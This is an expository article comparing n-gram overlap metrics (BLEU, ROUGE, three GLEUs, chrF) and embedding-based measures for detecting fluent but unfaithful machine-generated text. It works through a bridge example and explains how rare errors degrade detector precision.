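# Measuring fluent but unfaithful machine-generated text: n-gram overlap and embedding similarity compared

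## Fluent text that departs from its source, and how a detector of it is tested

Programs that translate, summarise or answer questions can write fluent sentences that their input does not support. Readers have trouble catching these errors because the usual warning sign, broken language, is absent. Researchers therefore look for automatic scores that flag them. The oldest scores count the words that the program's text shares with a human-written text, while newer ones compare numerical representations of meaning.

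*Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example of a fluent translation that departs from its source. A sentence in the Chinese transcript of a TED talk literally means that crow parents also teach their children these kinds of skills. A neural translation system trained on general text translated it as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". The same software, trained only on TED talks, produced "and the crow parents taught their kids like this", which is clumsy but correct.

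The Chinese sentence is the source, the input that the system's text must be true to. In summarisation the source is a document, and in question answering it may be a set of retrieved passages. The output is the text the system produces. A reference is a text that a person wrote as a good output for the same source. In this example the reference is the speaker's original English, "parents seem to be teaching their young", which doesn't mention crows. The Chinese translation does mention them, though an English listener would gather this from context. A faithful translation back into English therefore includes the word "crows", which the reference lacks. A reference-based metric compares the output with the reference, so it can give a low score to a translation that would score well on a source-based metric, which compares the output with the source.

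Fluency is how well formed and natural a text reads, whatever its meaning. Adequacy, a term from translation, is how much of the intended meaning the output preserves. The sentence about going to bed is fluent but has no adequacy. Such text is also called detached output. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, distinguish full detachment from strong detachment, where a small part of the source survives. In one case of strong detachment, a German complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station.

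Newer systems still produce fluent text that departs from its source when they have seen little text in a language. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic in 36 languages. Translations from widely used languages were good, but GPT-5.4 translated a remark about sunset clauses for surveillance from Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, as a statement that people have ten fingers and ten toes.

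### What counts as a hallucination

Outside translation, an output is usually called faithful if the source supports everything in it. It is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source mentions the matter. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished the two in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London but never gave the year of the election. A system's summary dated the election to 2016, which is correct but unfaithful because nothing in the article supports it. The same summary renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is neither faithful nor factual.

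A hallucination, in this sense, is output content that the source does not support. Paraphrases do not count, nor does anything a reader could infer from the source. Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations by where the material comes from:

- An intrinsic hallucination misuses content that is in the source. One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan, London and the mayoralty all appear in the article, but nothing there makes him a former mayor.
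- An extrinsic hallucination adds content that is not in the source, such as the year 2016 or the first name in "Nigel Goldsmith".

Extrinsic hallucinations can be true and may even improve a summary, but annotators found that more than 90% of those in the study were wrong.

Even these terms are not used consistently. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, as when a summary moves the approval of the first Ebola vaccine from 2019 to 2021, and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. By that definition, the phrase about Khan arguably moves from intrinsic to extrinsic, because the article does not settle whether he was ever mayor. Ji and colleagues also point out that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact" in factuality, which removes the distinction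 between factuality and faithfulness.

Researchers disagree about more than this boundary when they define hallucination. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, examined 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations. Most checked the output against the source, seven checked it against outside knowledge, and in eleven the standard was unclear. Five gave no definition. Translation researchers often use the word more narrowly. Guerreiro and colleagues reserve it for output detached from the source and class a mistranslated name as an ordinary error, because it is still an attempt to translate the source.

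With chatbots, the meaning of "hallucination" has shifted again, towards falsehood about the world. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would restrict it to wrong answers given without any expression of doubt. They argue that fluency no longer distinguishes hallucinations, since nearly all current output is fluent. Only 35% of the recent hallucination papers they audited define the term as a confident or plausible error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, suggest that much of the disagreement is about which "world" the output is checked against, and they want every evaluation to name its own. This is sensible for metrics too, because a score that compares an output with a document can test only faithfulness to that document. In closed-book question answering, where a model answers from what it learned in training,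 there is no source to be faithful to, so a hallucination is a wrong answer.

### Ways to compare two texts

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The reference "parents seem to be teaching their young" has seven 1-grams and six 2-grams, from "parents seem" to "their young". An n-gram metric counts how many n-grams the output and the reference share. In a single short sentence, this count can be a weak signal. The good translation about crows shares two words with the reference, "parents" and "their", while the sentence about going to bed shares one, "to". Neither shares a 2-gram with the reference.

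An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word or a sentence. A program learns the numbers from large amounts of text, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. "Taught" and "teaching" therefore have similar embeddings, although an exact word match treats them as unrelated.

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

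cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the result is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0, because the two vectors are at right angles. The value can range from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in a list doesn't change it.

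Two later kinds of tool are meant to test more directly whether the source supports the output. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether an output is correct or supported.

### Testing a metric against people

Every test of a metric starts with human labels. In the evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, people most often sorted outputs into categories; less often they rated them on a scale or highlighted the words in error. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read each of 2,500 pairs of article and summary, highlight the unsupported words, and class each highlighted span as intrinsic or extrinsic. The annotators were told to ignore the general quality of the writing. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia or Google to check whether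 the hallucinated claims were true.

People do not fully agree on such labels. When four evaluators scored the same 42 translations from Dinka for Bansal and colleagues, the share they rated as critically wrong ranged from 38% to 60%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.79 for the sets that all four had scored, a good value. Of the 64 evaluations in the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, 27 reported no agreement figure, so readers cannot tell how reliable the labels were.

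If the labels are graded, the next step is a correlation between the metric's scores x and the human scores y. Pearson's coefficient measures how nearly the two lie on a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Spearman's coefficient is the same formula applied to ranks, so it measures only how well the metric puts the outputs in the right order. Suppose people give four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Spearman's coefficient is 1 because the order is the same. Pearson's is 0.89 because the last score is far above the line through the other three.

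What a correlation with human scores shows about a metric depends on what each point represents. Bansal and colleagues found Pearson correlations with human scores of 0.94 for BLEU, the best-known word-overlap metric, and 0.97 for CHRF++, which also counts runs of letters. Each of their seven points was the average for a whole set of translations by one system from one language. This result tentatively supports using the metrics to tell a usable system from an unusable one, though seven points are few. It doesn't show that the metrics are reliable for any single sentence. When hallucinations are rare, even a high correlation over single sentences doesn't show that a metric can detect them, because it can grade ordinary translations well and still misjudge the one in two hundred that is detached from its source.

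Detection is a yes-or-no task, so it needs different statistics. The evaluator picks a score threshold, flags every output on the suspect side of it, and compares the flags with the human labels.

- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are hallucinations.
- Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags.

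A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucination as more suspect than a random good output. If two hallucinations get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good outputs get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a hallucination with a good output. The hallucination has the higher score in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

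### Why rare errors ruin precision

Recall and the false positive rate each look at one group of outputs, either the bad or the good. Precision mixes the groups, so it depends on their sizes. With recall R, false positive rate F and a share p of hallucinations among all outputs,

precision = Rp / [Rp + F(1 − p)]

Take a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and run it on 10,000 outputs.

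| Hallucinations among 10,000 outputs | Hallucinations flagged | Good outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 20 | 18 | 499 | 3% |

The detector is the same in every row, but in the bottom row, someone who checks its flags reads about 28 good outputs for each hallucination found. Hallucination rates this low are normal in translation, where Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 0.2% to 2%. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, more than 70% contained a hallucination. A detector with the same recall and false positive rate on both tasks can therefore be excellent for summarization and nearly useless for translation.

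In *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, experts found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 authentic reviews. A model fine-tuned for the task flagged all 20, but its false positive rate of 22.1% meant that it flagged 272 reviews in total, for a precision of about 7%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was only prompted to do the task, found 17 of the 20 with a false positive rate of 0.3%, or about three false alarms, for a precision near 85%. A journal with staff to read 272 reviews may prefer the fine-tuned model, but that model would be unsuitable for rejecting reviews automatically.

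AUROC does not change with the share of hallucinations, so it hides how many false alarms a detector raises when hallucinations are rare. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tests detectors that look for the exact point where a hallucination begins. Only 2.4% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its main dataset are such points. A simple baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.900, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, is 0.330. That is far above the 0.024 of a random detector but still means many false alarms.

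The precision-recall area can also make a detector look better than it is. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), one medical model hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers about endoscopy images. A detector with an AUROC of 50%, no better than chance, had a precision-recall area of 77%. Reports of either figure should also give the share of hallucinations.

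Because hallucinations are rare, collecting labeled examples also takes a lot of reading. At a rate of 0.2%, an annotator has to read 500 random translations on average to find one hallucination, and 50,000 to find 100. Guerreiro and colleagues instead drew 3,415 translations from those that various detectors had ranked worst, out of about 1.3 million. Even so, 60% of the sample was correct and only 9% was hallucinated. Recall measured on this sample may be too high, because it excludes hallucinations that none of the detectors ranked among the worst.

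A detector's precision cannot be measured without human labels on natural output, as *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, acknowledges. Its detector flagged 129 sentences from one system, and an embedding-based check flagged only 36 of those. The other 93 may be fluent hallucinations or false alarms. Inspection showed that harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", caused some false alarms.

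### Three outputs for one source

A small invented example lets the reader compare metrics by hand. In the source, a bridge closed on a Monday after a flood, and the reference has the same meaning. The texts are in lower case without punctuation to keep the counting simple.

| Text | Wording | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | the bridge was closed on monday after the flood | same meaning |
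| Output A | flooding shut the bridge on monday | faithful paraphrase |
| Output B | the staff were very friendly and helpful | detached |
| Output C | the bridge was opened on monday after the flood | false by one word |

All three outputs are fluent, so a grammar check would pass them all. A good detector should pass A and flag B and C. Output B is real and comes from the data of Guerreiro and colleagues, where a system produced it for a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and marvelling at the view. Output C is invented but has real counterparts. Bansal and colleagues record a translation from Kanuri in which Turkey was sending ventilators to Spain, when it had seized ventilators bound for Spain.

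In a summary, C would be an intrinsic hallucination by Maynez and colleagues' definition, because it takes the bridge, the day and the flood from the source but reverses what happened. In a translation, it would be an ordinary mistranslation under Guerreiro and colleagues' taxonomy, because it is not detached from the source. C is the most dangerous of the three for anyone deciding whether to drive to the bridge.

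## Counting shared word sequences: BLEU, ROUGE and three metrics called GLEU

Most of the older automatic scores start by counting the n-grams that the output shares with a reference. They differ in what they divide that count by and in what their inventors wanted to measure. None of the inventors set out to detect hallucinations, but translation researchers later used the scores for that, with mixed results.

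### BLEU

Researchers at IBM introduced BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2001 to measure how close a machine translation comes to a professional human one. It is based on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Repeating a common word can inflate this score. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat", an output that repeats "the" seven times has a precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the precision falls to 2/7.

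For n-grams of length n, the clipped precision is

pₙ = Σ min(count in output, count in reference) / Σ count in output

The full score, as Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* sets it out, combines the precisions for lengths 1 to 4:

BLEU = min(1, exp(1 − r/c)) · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output, in words. The first factor is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score of a system that gets high precision by printing only the few words most likely to be correct. All the sums run over a whole test set because BLEU was designed to compare systems, not to grade single sentences.

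*Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) reports an early test in which twenty people rated English translations of 50 Chinese sentences, produced by three machine translation systems and two human translators. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten judges who spoke only English, and so could not check the translations against the Chinese, and 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers. Each correlation was based on only five data points, one for each system or translator. Because two of the five were human translators, the gap in quality was wide and easy to detect.

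The same researchers varied the length of the n-grams on French and Spanish texts. Single words predicted adequacy best, while longer n-grams tracked fluency better. They warned that a single score can't track both qualities unless the two rise and fall together, which they don't do in detached output.

### ROUGE

BLEU divides by the size of the output. ROUGE, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced for summaries in 2004, divides by the size of the reference:

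ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that the output matches) / (all n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. Recall suits summarisation, where a common fault is leaving out something important. Many later papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean 2PR/(P + R) of precision P and recall R.

ROUGE-L replaces fixed n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words, the output n, and the subsequence LCS, then

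R = LCS/m, P = LCS/n, F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and β = 1 gives F1. Lin shows ROUGE-L's advantage over ROUGE-2 with the reference "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one 2-gram with it, so ROUGE-2 can't separate them. ROUGE-L ranks them correctly, giving 0.75 to the first and 0.5 to the second, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

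Lin tested ROUGE on three years of data from the Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest run for the US standards agency NIST. For summaries of single documents in 2002, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.99 with human scores. For 100-word summaries of several documents in 2003, the correlation was only 0.50 using one reference. Each data point was again the average for a whole system. The judges went through a human-written summary unit by unit and estimated how much of its content the system's summary covered, so an invented sentence in the output would not have lowered the score. These correlations therefore don't show how well ROUGE agrees with direct judgements of faithfulness, which later studies of summarisation examined.

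### Three metrics called GLEU

Three groups of researchers have given the name GLEU to three unrelated formulas.

Mutton, Dras and colleagues (2007), in *GLEU*, wanted a score for fluency alone. They objected that metrics such as BLEU conflate two things. A match with the reference is evidence of the right content, but it is also a run of words from a human text and so evidence of natural wording. Their GLEU (GrammaticaLity Evaluation Utility) uses neither a reference nor the source. It runs the output through three parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and collects four signs of trouble:

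- the number of disconnected fragments that the Connexor parser returns
- how improbable the Collins parser's best analysis is
- the share of words that the Link Grammar parser has to delete before it can analyse the sentence
- the share of Link Grammar's candidate analyses that break its own rules

A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, used these signs to learn to separate 1,000 real news sentences from 1,000 strings assembled word by word. A sentence's GLEU score is its distance from the boundary.

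To test GLEU on text of varying fluency, Mutton and colleagues cut Reuters news into pieces of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 24 words and joined them into 24-word sentences. Longer pieces give more natural sentences. Twenty native English speakers scored 50 of these sentences for fluency, with instructions to ignore the content. GLEU's correlation with their scores was 0.40, against 0.34 for the best single parser sign. The correlation between pairs of judges averaged 0.70, and the lowest was 0.47. On 60 further sentences, half of them from new generation methods, GLEU's correlation was 0.47. On all the sentences together it was 0.43, nearly twice that of the best single sign. Combining the signs helped because individual parsers were unreliable. Two kinds of machine-made sentence scored higher than real news on the Collins parser, although people rated them less than half as fluent.

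These are moderate correlations on artificial text, so they are weak evidence of how the metric would rank the polished sentences of a current system. Even a perfect version of the metric would pass all three outputs in the bridge example, as any grammar check would.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), by Wu and colleagues, has a different GLEU, which they made for training. They wanted to reward a translation system for each good sentence, and BLEU behaves badly on single sentences. Because it multiplies the four precisions together, an output that shares no 4-gram with the reference scores zero, however many shorter n-grams match. Mutton and colleagues cite a study in which sentence-level BLEU had a correlation of only 0.25 with human judgements, when the least agreeing pair of judges had 0.46. Google's GLEU pools all n-grams of lengths 1 to 4 into one count:

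GLEU = min(matches / n-grams in output, matches / n-grams in reference)

Google's GLEU is the smaller of n-gram precision and recall, or equivalently the number of matching n-grams divided by the n-gram count of whichever text has more. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if the output and reference are swapped. The Google researchers report that it agrees quite well with BLEU over a whole test set. The `neuralmonkey.evaluators.gleu` module in the translation toolkit Neural Monkey implements this version.

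The third GLEU scores grammar corrections. Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues published it in 2015 and revised it in *GLEU Without Tuning* (2016) after finding that users had to readjust one of its weights whenever the number of references changed. In grammar correction, the source is a faulty sentence in the same language and most of it should stay the same, so an output that copies it unchanged already shares most of its words with the reference. The revised formula keeps BLEU's structure but changes the precision by subtracting from the matches any n-gram that the output shares with the source more often than with the reference.

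Suppose the source is "the bridge were closed" and the reference is "the bridge was closed". An output that copies the source matches three of four words, so its single-word precision under BLEU is 0.75. GLEU subtracts one match because "were" occurs in the source but not in the reference, which lowers the precision to 0.50. The output "the bridge is closed" also matches three words, but its precision is 0.75 under both metrics because "is" does not come from the source. *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) gives this sensitivity to mere copying as GLEU's advantage over BLEU.

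Napoles and colleagues compared the metrics with a human ranking of 12 correction systems and the uncorrected source. Revised GLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the human ranking, while BLEU's was −0.13, so BLEU tended slightly to favour the worse systems. But the revision lowered GLEU's Spearman correlation from 0.56 to 0.40. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey, notes that researchers often cite the 2015 paper for scores they computed with the 2016 formula.

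| Metric | What it compares | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| GLEU of Mutton and colleagues | nothing; it parses the output alone | fluency |
| Google's GLEU | output and reference | quality of a single translated sentence |
| GLEU of Napoles and colleagues | output, reference and faulty source | quality of a grammatical correction |

Only Google's version applies to the bridge example as a test of content.

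### The bridge example, scored

The reference is "the bridge was closed on monday after the flood". Output A is the paraphrase "flooding shut the bridge on monday", B is the detached sentence about friendly staff, and C is the claim that the bridge was opened. Each cell below gives the number of n-grams an output shares with the reference, out of the output's total.

| Length of n-gram | In the reference | A | B | C |
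|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 8 of 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 30 | 6 of 18 | 1 of 22 | 20 of 30 |

F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts. For A, ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 4 / (6 + 9) = 0.53. Google's GLEU divides the total matches by 30 in every column, so A scores 6/30 = 0.20. BLEU for C is (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) = 0.60.

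chrF, which Maja Popović proposed in 2015, counts runs of letters instead of words. It averages precision and recall over runs of one to six letters, usually ignoring spaces, and combines them with the same F formula as ROUGE-L. The common version, chrF2, sets β = 2, which gives recall more weight. chrF++ also counts single words and 2-grams. Every run of letters within "flood" also occurs in "flooding", so A now gets credit for that word.

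| Metric | A, faithful paraphrase | B, detached | C, false by one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Google's GLEU | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| chrF2 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

The false sentence (C) scores higher than the faithful paraphrase (A) on every metric, so any threshold that accepts A also accepts C. Every metric except BLEU scores the detached output (B) lowest, so a threshold can reject one of the two hallucinations. If A is labelled good and B and C bad, AUROC is 0.5 for every metric except BLEU, which gets 0.25 because it gives A and B the same score.

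C scores well because one wrong word can spoil only a few n-grams: at most one of length 1, two of length 2, and so on. The effect on the score is therefore very small in a longer text. If a 100-word summary copies the reference except for one word, that change lowers ROUGE-1 by about 0.01 and ROUGE-2 by about 0.02. The drop is the same whether "closed" becomes "shut" or "opened", because overlap metrics don't measure whether a replacement changes the meaning. Comparing runs of letters doesn't help here either, since chrF gives "opened" a little credit for sharing its last two letters with "closed".

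A has the opposite problem. It describes the closure and the flood in different words, and every metric except chrF treats "flooding" and "flood" as unrelated. Extra references with different wording would raise A's score, but C would keep all its matches. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) makes the same point with a good translation that shares one word with the reference and a bad one that shares three of four. It also cites an evaluation in which the system that people rated best ranked sixth of seven by BLEU.

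In *Hallucination in Neural NLG*, Reiter (2018) suggested that hallucination might partly explain why BLEU predicts human ratings poorly for programs that write text from data. He was puzzled that BLEU did acceptably in translation. He reasoned that either neural translation systems did not hallucinate or their users did not much mind, and he found both possibilities surprising. A simpler explanation is that hallucinations in translation are too rare to affect the average.

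### How the length of the output changes the score

BLEU can score a short true sentence below a long false one. "The bridge was closed" is faithful, and all its n-grams are in the reference, so its four precisions are 1. But it has four words and the reference has nine, so the brevity penalty, exp(1 − 9/4), reduces its score to 0.29. That is about half the score of C, which says the opposite. The penalty is fair for measuring translation quality, since the day and the flood are missing, but not for measuring faithfulness, because leaving something out does not make the rest false.

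Recall has the reverse problem. Adding "and the staff were very friendly and helpful" to output A introduces a clear hallucination, yet raises its ROUGE-1 recall from 4/9 to 5/9, because the reference has a second "the" that the added one matches. F1 falls from 0.53 to 0.43 and Google's GLEU from 0.20 to 0.14, but these drops are not evidence of hallucination. Both scores would fall just as much if the added words were a true detail that the source contains and the reference omits.

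Lin's contest gave β a very large value, so the score used only recall. This was reasonable because the summaries had set lengths, so a system could not gain much by writing more. When lengths are free, as with chatbots, recall partly measures how much the system wrote. A study that compares ROUGE scores between short and long outputs should report which version it used and how long the outputs were.

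### Overlap as a detector of hallucinations in translation

Translation researchers worried most about detached outputs like B, the only kind of error that overlap can catch. To provoke such outputs, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) looked for sentences that a system translated well until they added a single word to the source. Later researchers cite their paper, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, under the name of its co-author Katherine Lee.

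The test needs a score that falls to zero only when two texts have almost nothing in common. According to anwarvic, in *Hallucination*, a set of notes on the paper, the researchers adjusted BLEU by giving 1-grams a weight of 1.0 and 2-grams 0.8 and dropping the longer n-grams. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Translate the source and compare the output with the reference. Keep the sentence only if adjusted BLEU is above 0.09, which the researchers took as the floor for an acceptable translation.
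2. Insert one word into the source and translate it again.
3. Compare the new output with the old one. If adjusted BLEU is below 0.01, count a hallucination.

With the weights as exponents and the usual brevity penalty, adjusted BLEU against the bridge reference is 0.19 for A, 0 for B and 0.71 for C. As the inventors intended, the free paraphrase (A) passes the cut-offs and the detached sentence (B) fails. But C also passes, so a system that switched from "closed" to "opened" because of one stray word would pass the test.

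According to anwarvic, the test made an early neural system hallucinate on 73% of German sentences when the system picked the most likely word at each step, and on 48% when it tracked several candidate translations. A small transformer, the design behind later systems, hallucinated about 15% of the time. These rates measure how vulnerable the systems were to attack, but users would encounter hallucinations far less often.

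Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used a narrower version of the test to ask why some sentences are so fragile. They inserted 30 common words, one at a time, and only at the beginning of the sentence, which they considered the most reliable position for producing hallucinations. They hypothesised that the system has memorised the fragile sentences from its training data. To measure memorisation, they trained ten systems on different random parts of 160,000 German-English pairs. A pair's memorisation value is the difference in chrF on that sentence between systems trained on the pair and systems that were not.

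When memorisation was measured with chrF, 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences produced at least one hallucination, compared with 1 of 100 random sentences. With BLEU, the counts were 42 and 2. With exact agreement between whole sentences, a much coarser measure, they were 8 and 4. The memorised sentences were more likely to produce hallucinations each time, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the metric. Raunak and colleagues preferred overlap to softer comparisons of meaning because reproducing the exact wording is stronger evidence of memorisation. The strictness about wording that hurts output A is therefore useful for detecting memorisation.

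As a definition of hallucination, however, the test misses natural hallucinations, those that occur without any tampering with the input. If a system's translation of the ordinary source is already detached from it, the output has almost no overlap with the reference, and the first step discards the sentence. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes artificial changes to the input as a workaround for the rarity of natural cases. It looks for symptoms inside the model on artificial inputs and then checks whether the same symptoms appear on natural text.

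Other researchers defined a hallucination as a translation with a very low score against the reference, without inserting a word. Müller and Sennrich did this in 2021 with chrF. A cut-off for chrF must be higher than one for adjusted BLEU, because any two English sentences share letters. Output B matches 25 of the reference's 39 letters, counted singly, and has a chrF2 of 0.15.

Later researchers objected that such a threshold finds bad translations in general. An output that stops after two words, copies the German or gets most of the words wrong can fall below it without being detached text. The four types of failure in anwarvic's summary of the 2018 paper include outputs left in the source language and outputs that jump to the end of the sentence. Raunak and colleagues excluded copied and shortened outputs as separate faults and kept two types of natural hallucination, detached text and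 "oscillatory" text that repeats the same phrase. Guerreiro and colleagues' taxonomy draws a finer distinction, separating ordinary mistranslations from detached output. A correct translation can fall below the threshold too. "High water shut the crossing monday" shares no 2-gram with the bridge reference, so its adjusted BLEU is 0.

Test-set BLEU cannot replace a hallucination detector, because the system with the highest score may hallucinate the most on particular sentences. Raunak and colleagues added about 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the training data and then checked 21 sentences by hand. A system trained on clean data hallucinated on none of them and had a BLEU of 33.65 on the regular test set. One trained with random mismatched pairs hallucinated on seven and had a BLEU of 33.75. When the added data paired each of the 21 source sentences with a thousand unrelated translations,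 16 of the 21 outputs were oscillatory, and test-set BLEU rose to 34.03.

Checking by hand is slow, so Raunak and colleagues also tried counting n-grams without a reference. They flagged an output if its most repeated 4-gram occurred at least two more times than the most repeated 4-gram in the source, or if the system gave the same output for several different sources. They counted a flagged output as a hallucination only if it was also among the 1% of outputs least similar to their sources, as measured by cross-lingual embeddings. Among a million translations by the system trained on random mismatched pairs, the rule for identical outputs flagged thousands and the repetition rule flagged 154. None of those 154 was in the bottom 1% for similarity, so the combined detector missed any oscillatory hallucinations among them.

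## Comparing meanings as vectors: averaged embeddings, bag-of-vectors similarity, BERTScore and sentence encoders

Every overlap score ranked the false sentence about the bridge (output C) above the faithful paraphrase (output A), partly because exact matching treats "flood" and "flooding" as unrelated words. Embeddings fix this, but they also tend to place "closed" and "opened" close together because the two words appear in similar contexts. How much harm this does depends on how a metric turns embeddings into a score for a whole text, and on the task used to train the embeddings.

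### Averaging word embeddings

The simplest method adds up the embeddings of a text's n words and divides by n:

v(T) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

The score is the cosine similarity between v(output) and v(reference). Computing it takes a few lines of code with pretrained word embeddings, and the score drops only slightly when a paraphrase uses "shut" where the reference has "closed".

However, averaging discards word order, so "police killed the gunman" and "the gunman killed police" get identical vectors. Worse, as Martindale and colleagues point out, many unrelated sentences can share an average. Suppose an output has two words with the embeddings (3, 4, 0) and (3, −4, 0), and the reference has two with (3, 0, 4) and (3, 0, −4). Both averages are (3, 0, 0), so the cosine is 1, a perfect score. Yet the cosine between either output word and either reference word is only 0.36, which the score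 doesn't reflect because the method never compares individual words.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, so two sentences with different words are unlikely to have exactly the same average, but averaging still loses detail that matters in practice. On translations into English from six languages, Martindale and colleagues found that the similarity of averaged embeddings had a correlation of 0.30 with human adequacy scores, compared with 0.46 for sentence-level BLEU.

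### Bag-of-vectors sentence similarity

Martindale and colleagues therefore built a metric that does compare the words, bag-of-vectors sentence similarity (BVSS). They adapted it from a general method for comparing collections of items, which Steven Knox had presented in 2015. The idea is that a text with many dissimilar words contains more information than one whose words are all alike. To measure this, BVSS sorts the words into clusters:

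1. Start with each word of the text in its own cluster.
2. Merge two clusters if any word in one has an embedding close enough to that of any word in the other.
3. Stop when no more clusters can merge. The number left is the text's information, I.

The metric does this for the output S, for the reference R, and for all the words of both texts pooled together, S∪R. Then

BVSS = [I(S) + I(R) − I(S∪R)] / I(S∪R)

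If the texts have nothing in common, pooling them merges no clusters, so I(S∪R) equals I(S) + I(R) and the score is 0. If every word has a match in the other text, the score is normally 1.

Changing the denominator gives two directed forms:

- BVSS-reference divides by I(R). It is the share of the reference's information that the output also has, so a low value points to lost information.
- BVSS-system divides by I(S). It is the share of the output's information that the reference also has, so a low value points to added information, and possibly to a hallucination.

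The scores below for the bridge example use assumed word clusters, not real embeddings. "Flood" and "flooding" form one cluster, "closed", "shut" and "opened" form another, and "was" and "were" form a third. Every other word is its own cluster. The reference, "the bridge was closed on monday after the flood", has eight clusters because its two uses of "the" count once.

| Output | I(S) | I(S∪R) | BVSS | BVSS-reference | BVSS-system |
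|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, faithful paraphrase | 6 | 8 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/6 = 1 |
| B, detached | 7 | 13 | 2/13 = 0.15 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| C, false by one word | 8 | 8 | 8/8 = 1 | 8/8 = 1 | 8/8 = 1 |

If only identical words clustered, the same formula would give A 4/10, B 1/14 and C 7/9. Using vectors raises the paraphrase, A, from 0.40 to 0.75, well above the detached sentence, B. But the false word in C no longer lowers its score, which is now perfect. C therefore ranks first of the three, which is no improvement on the n-gram ranking.

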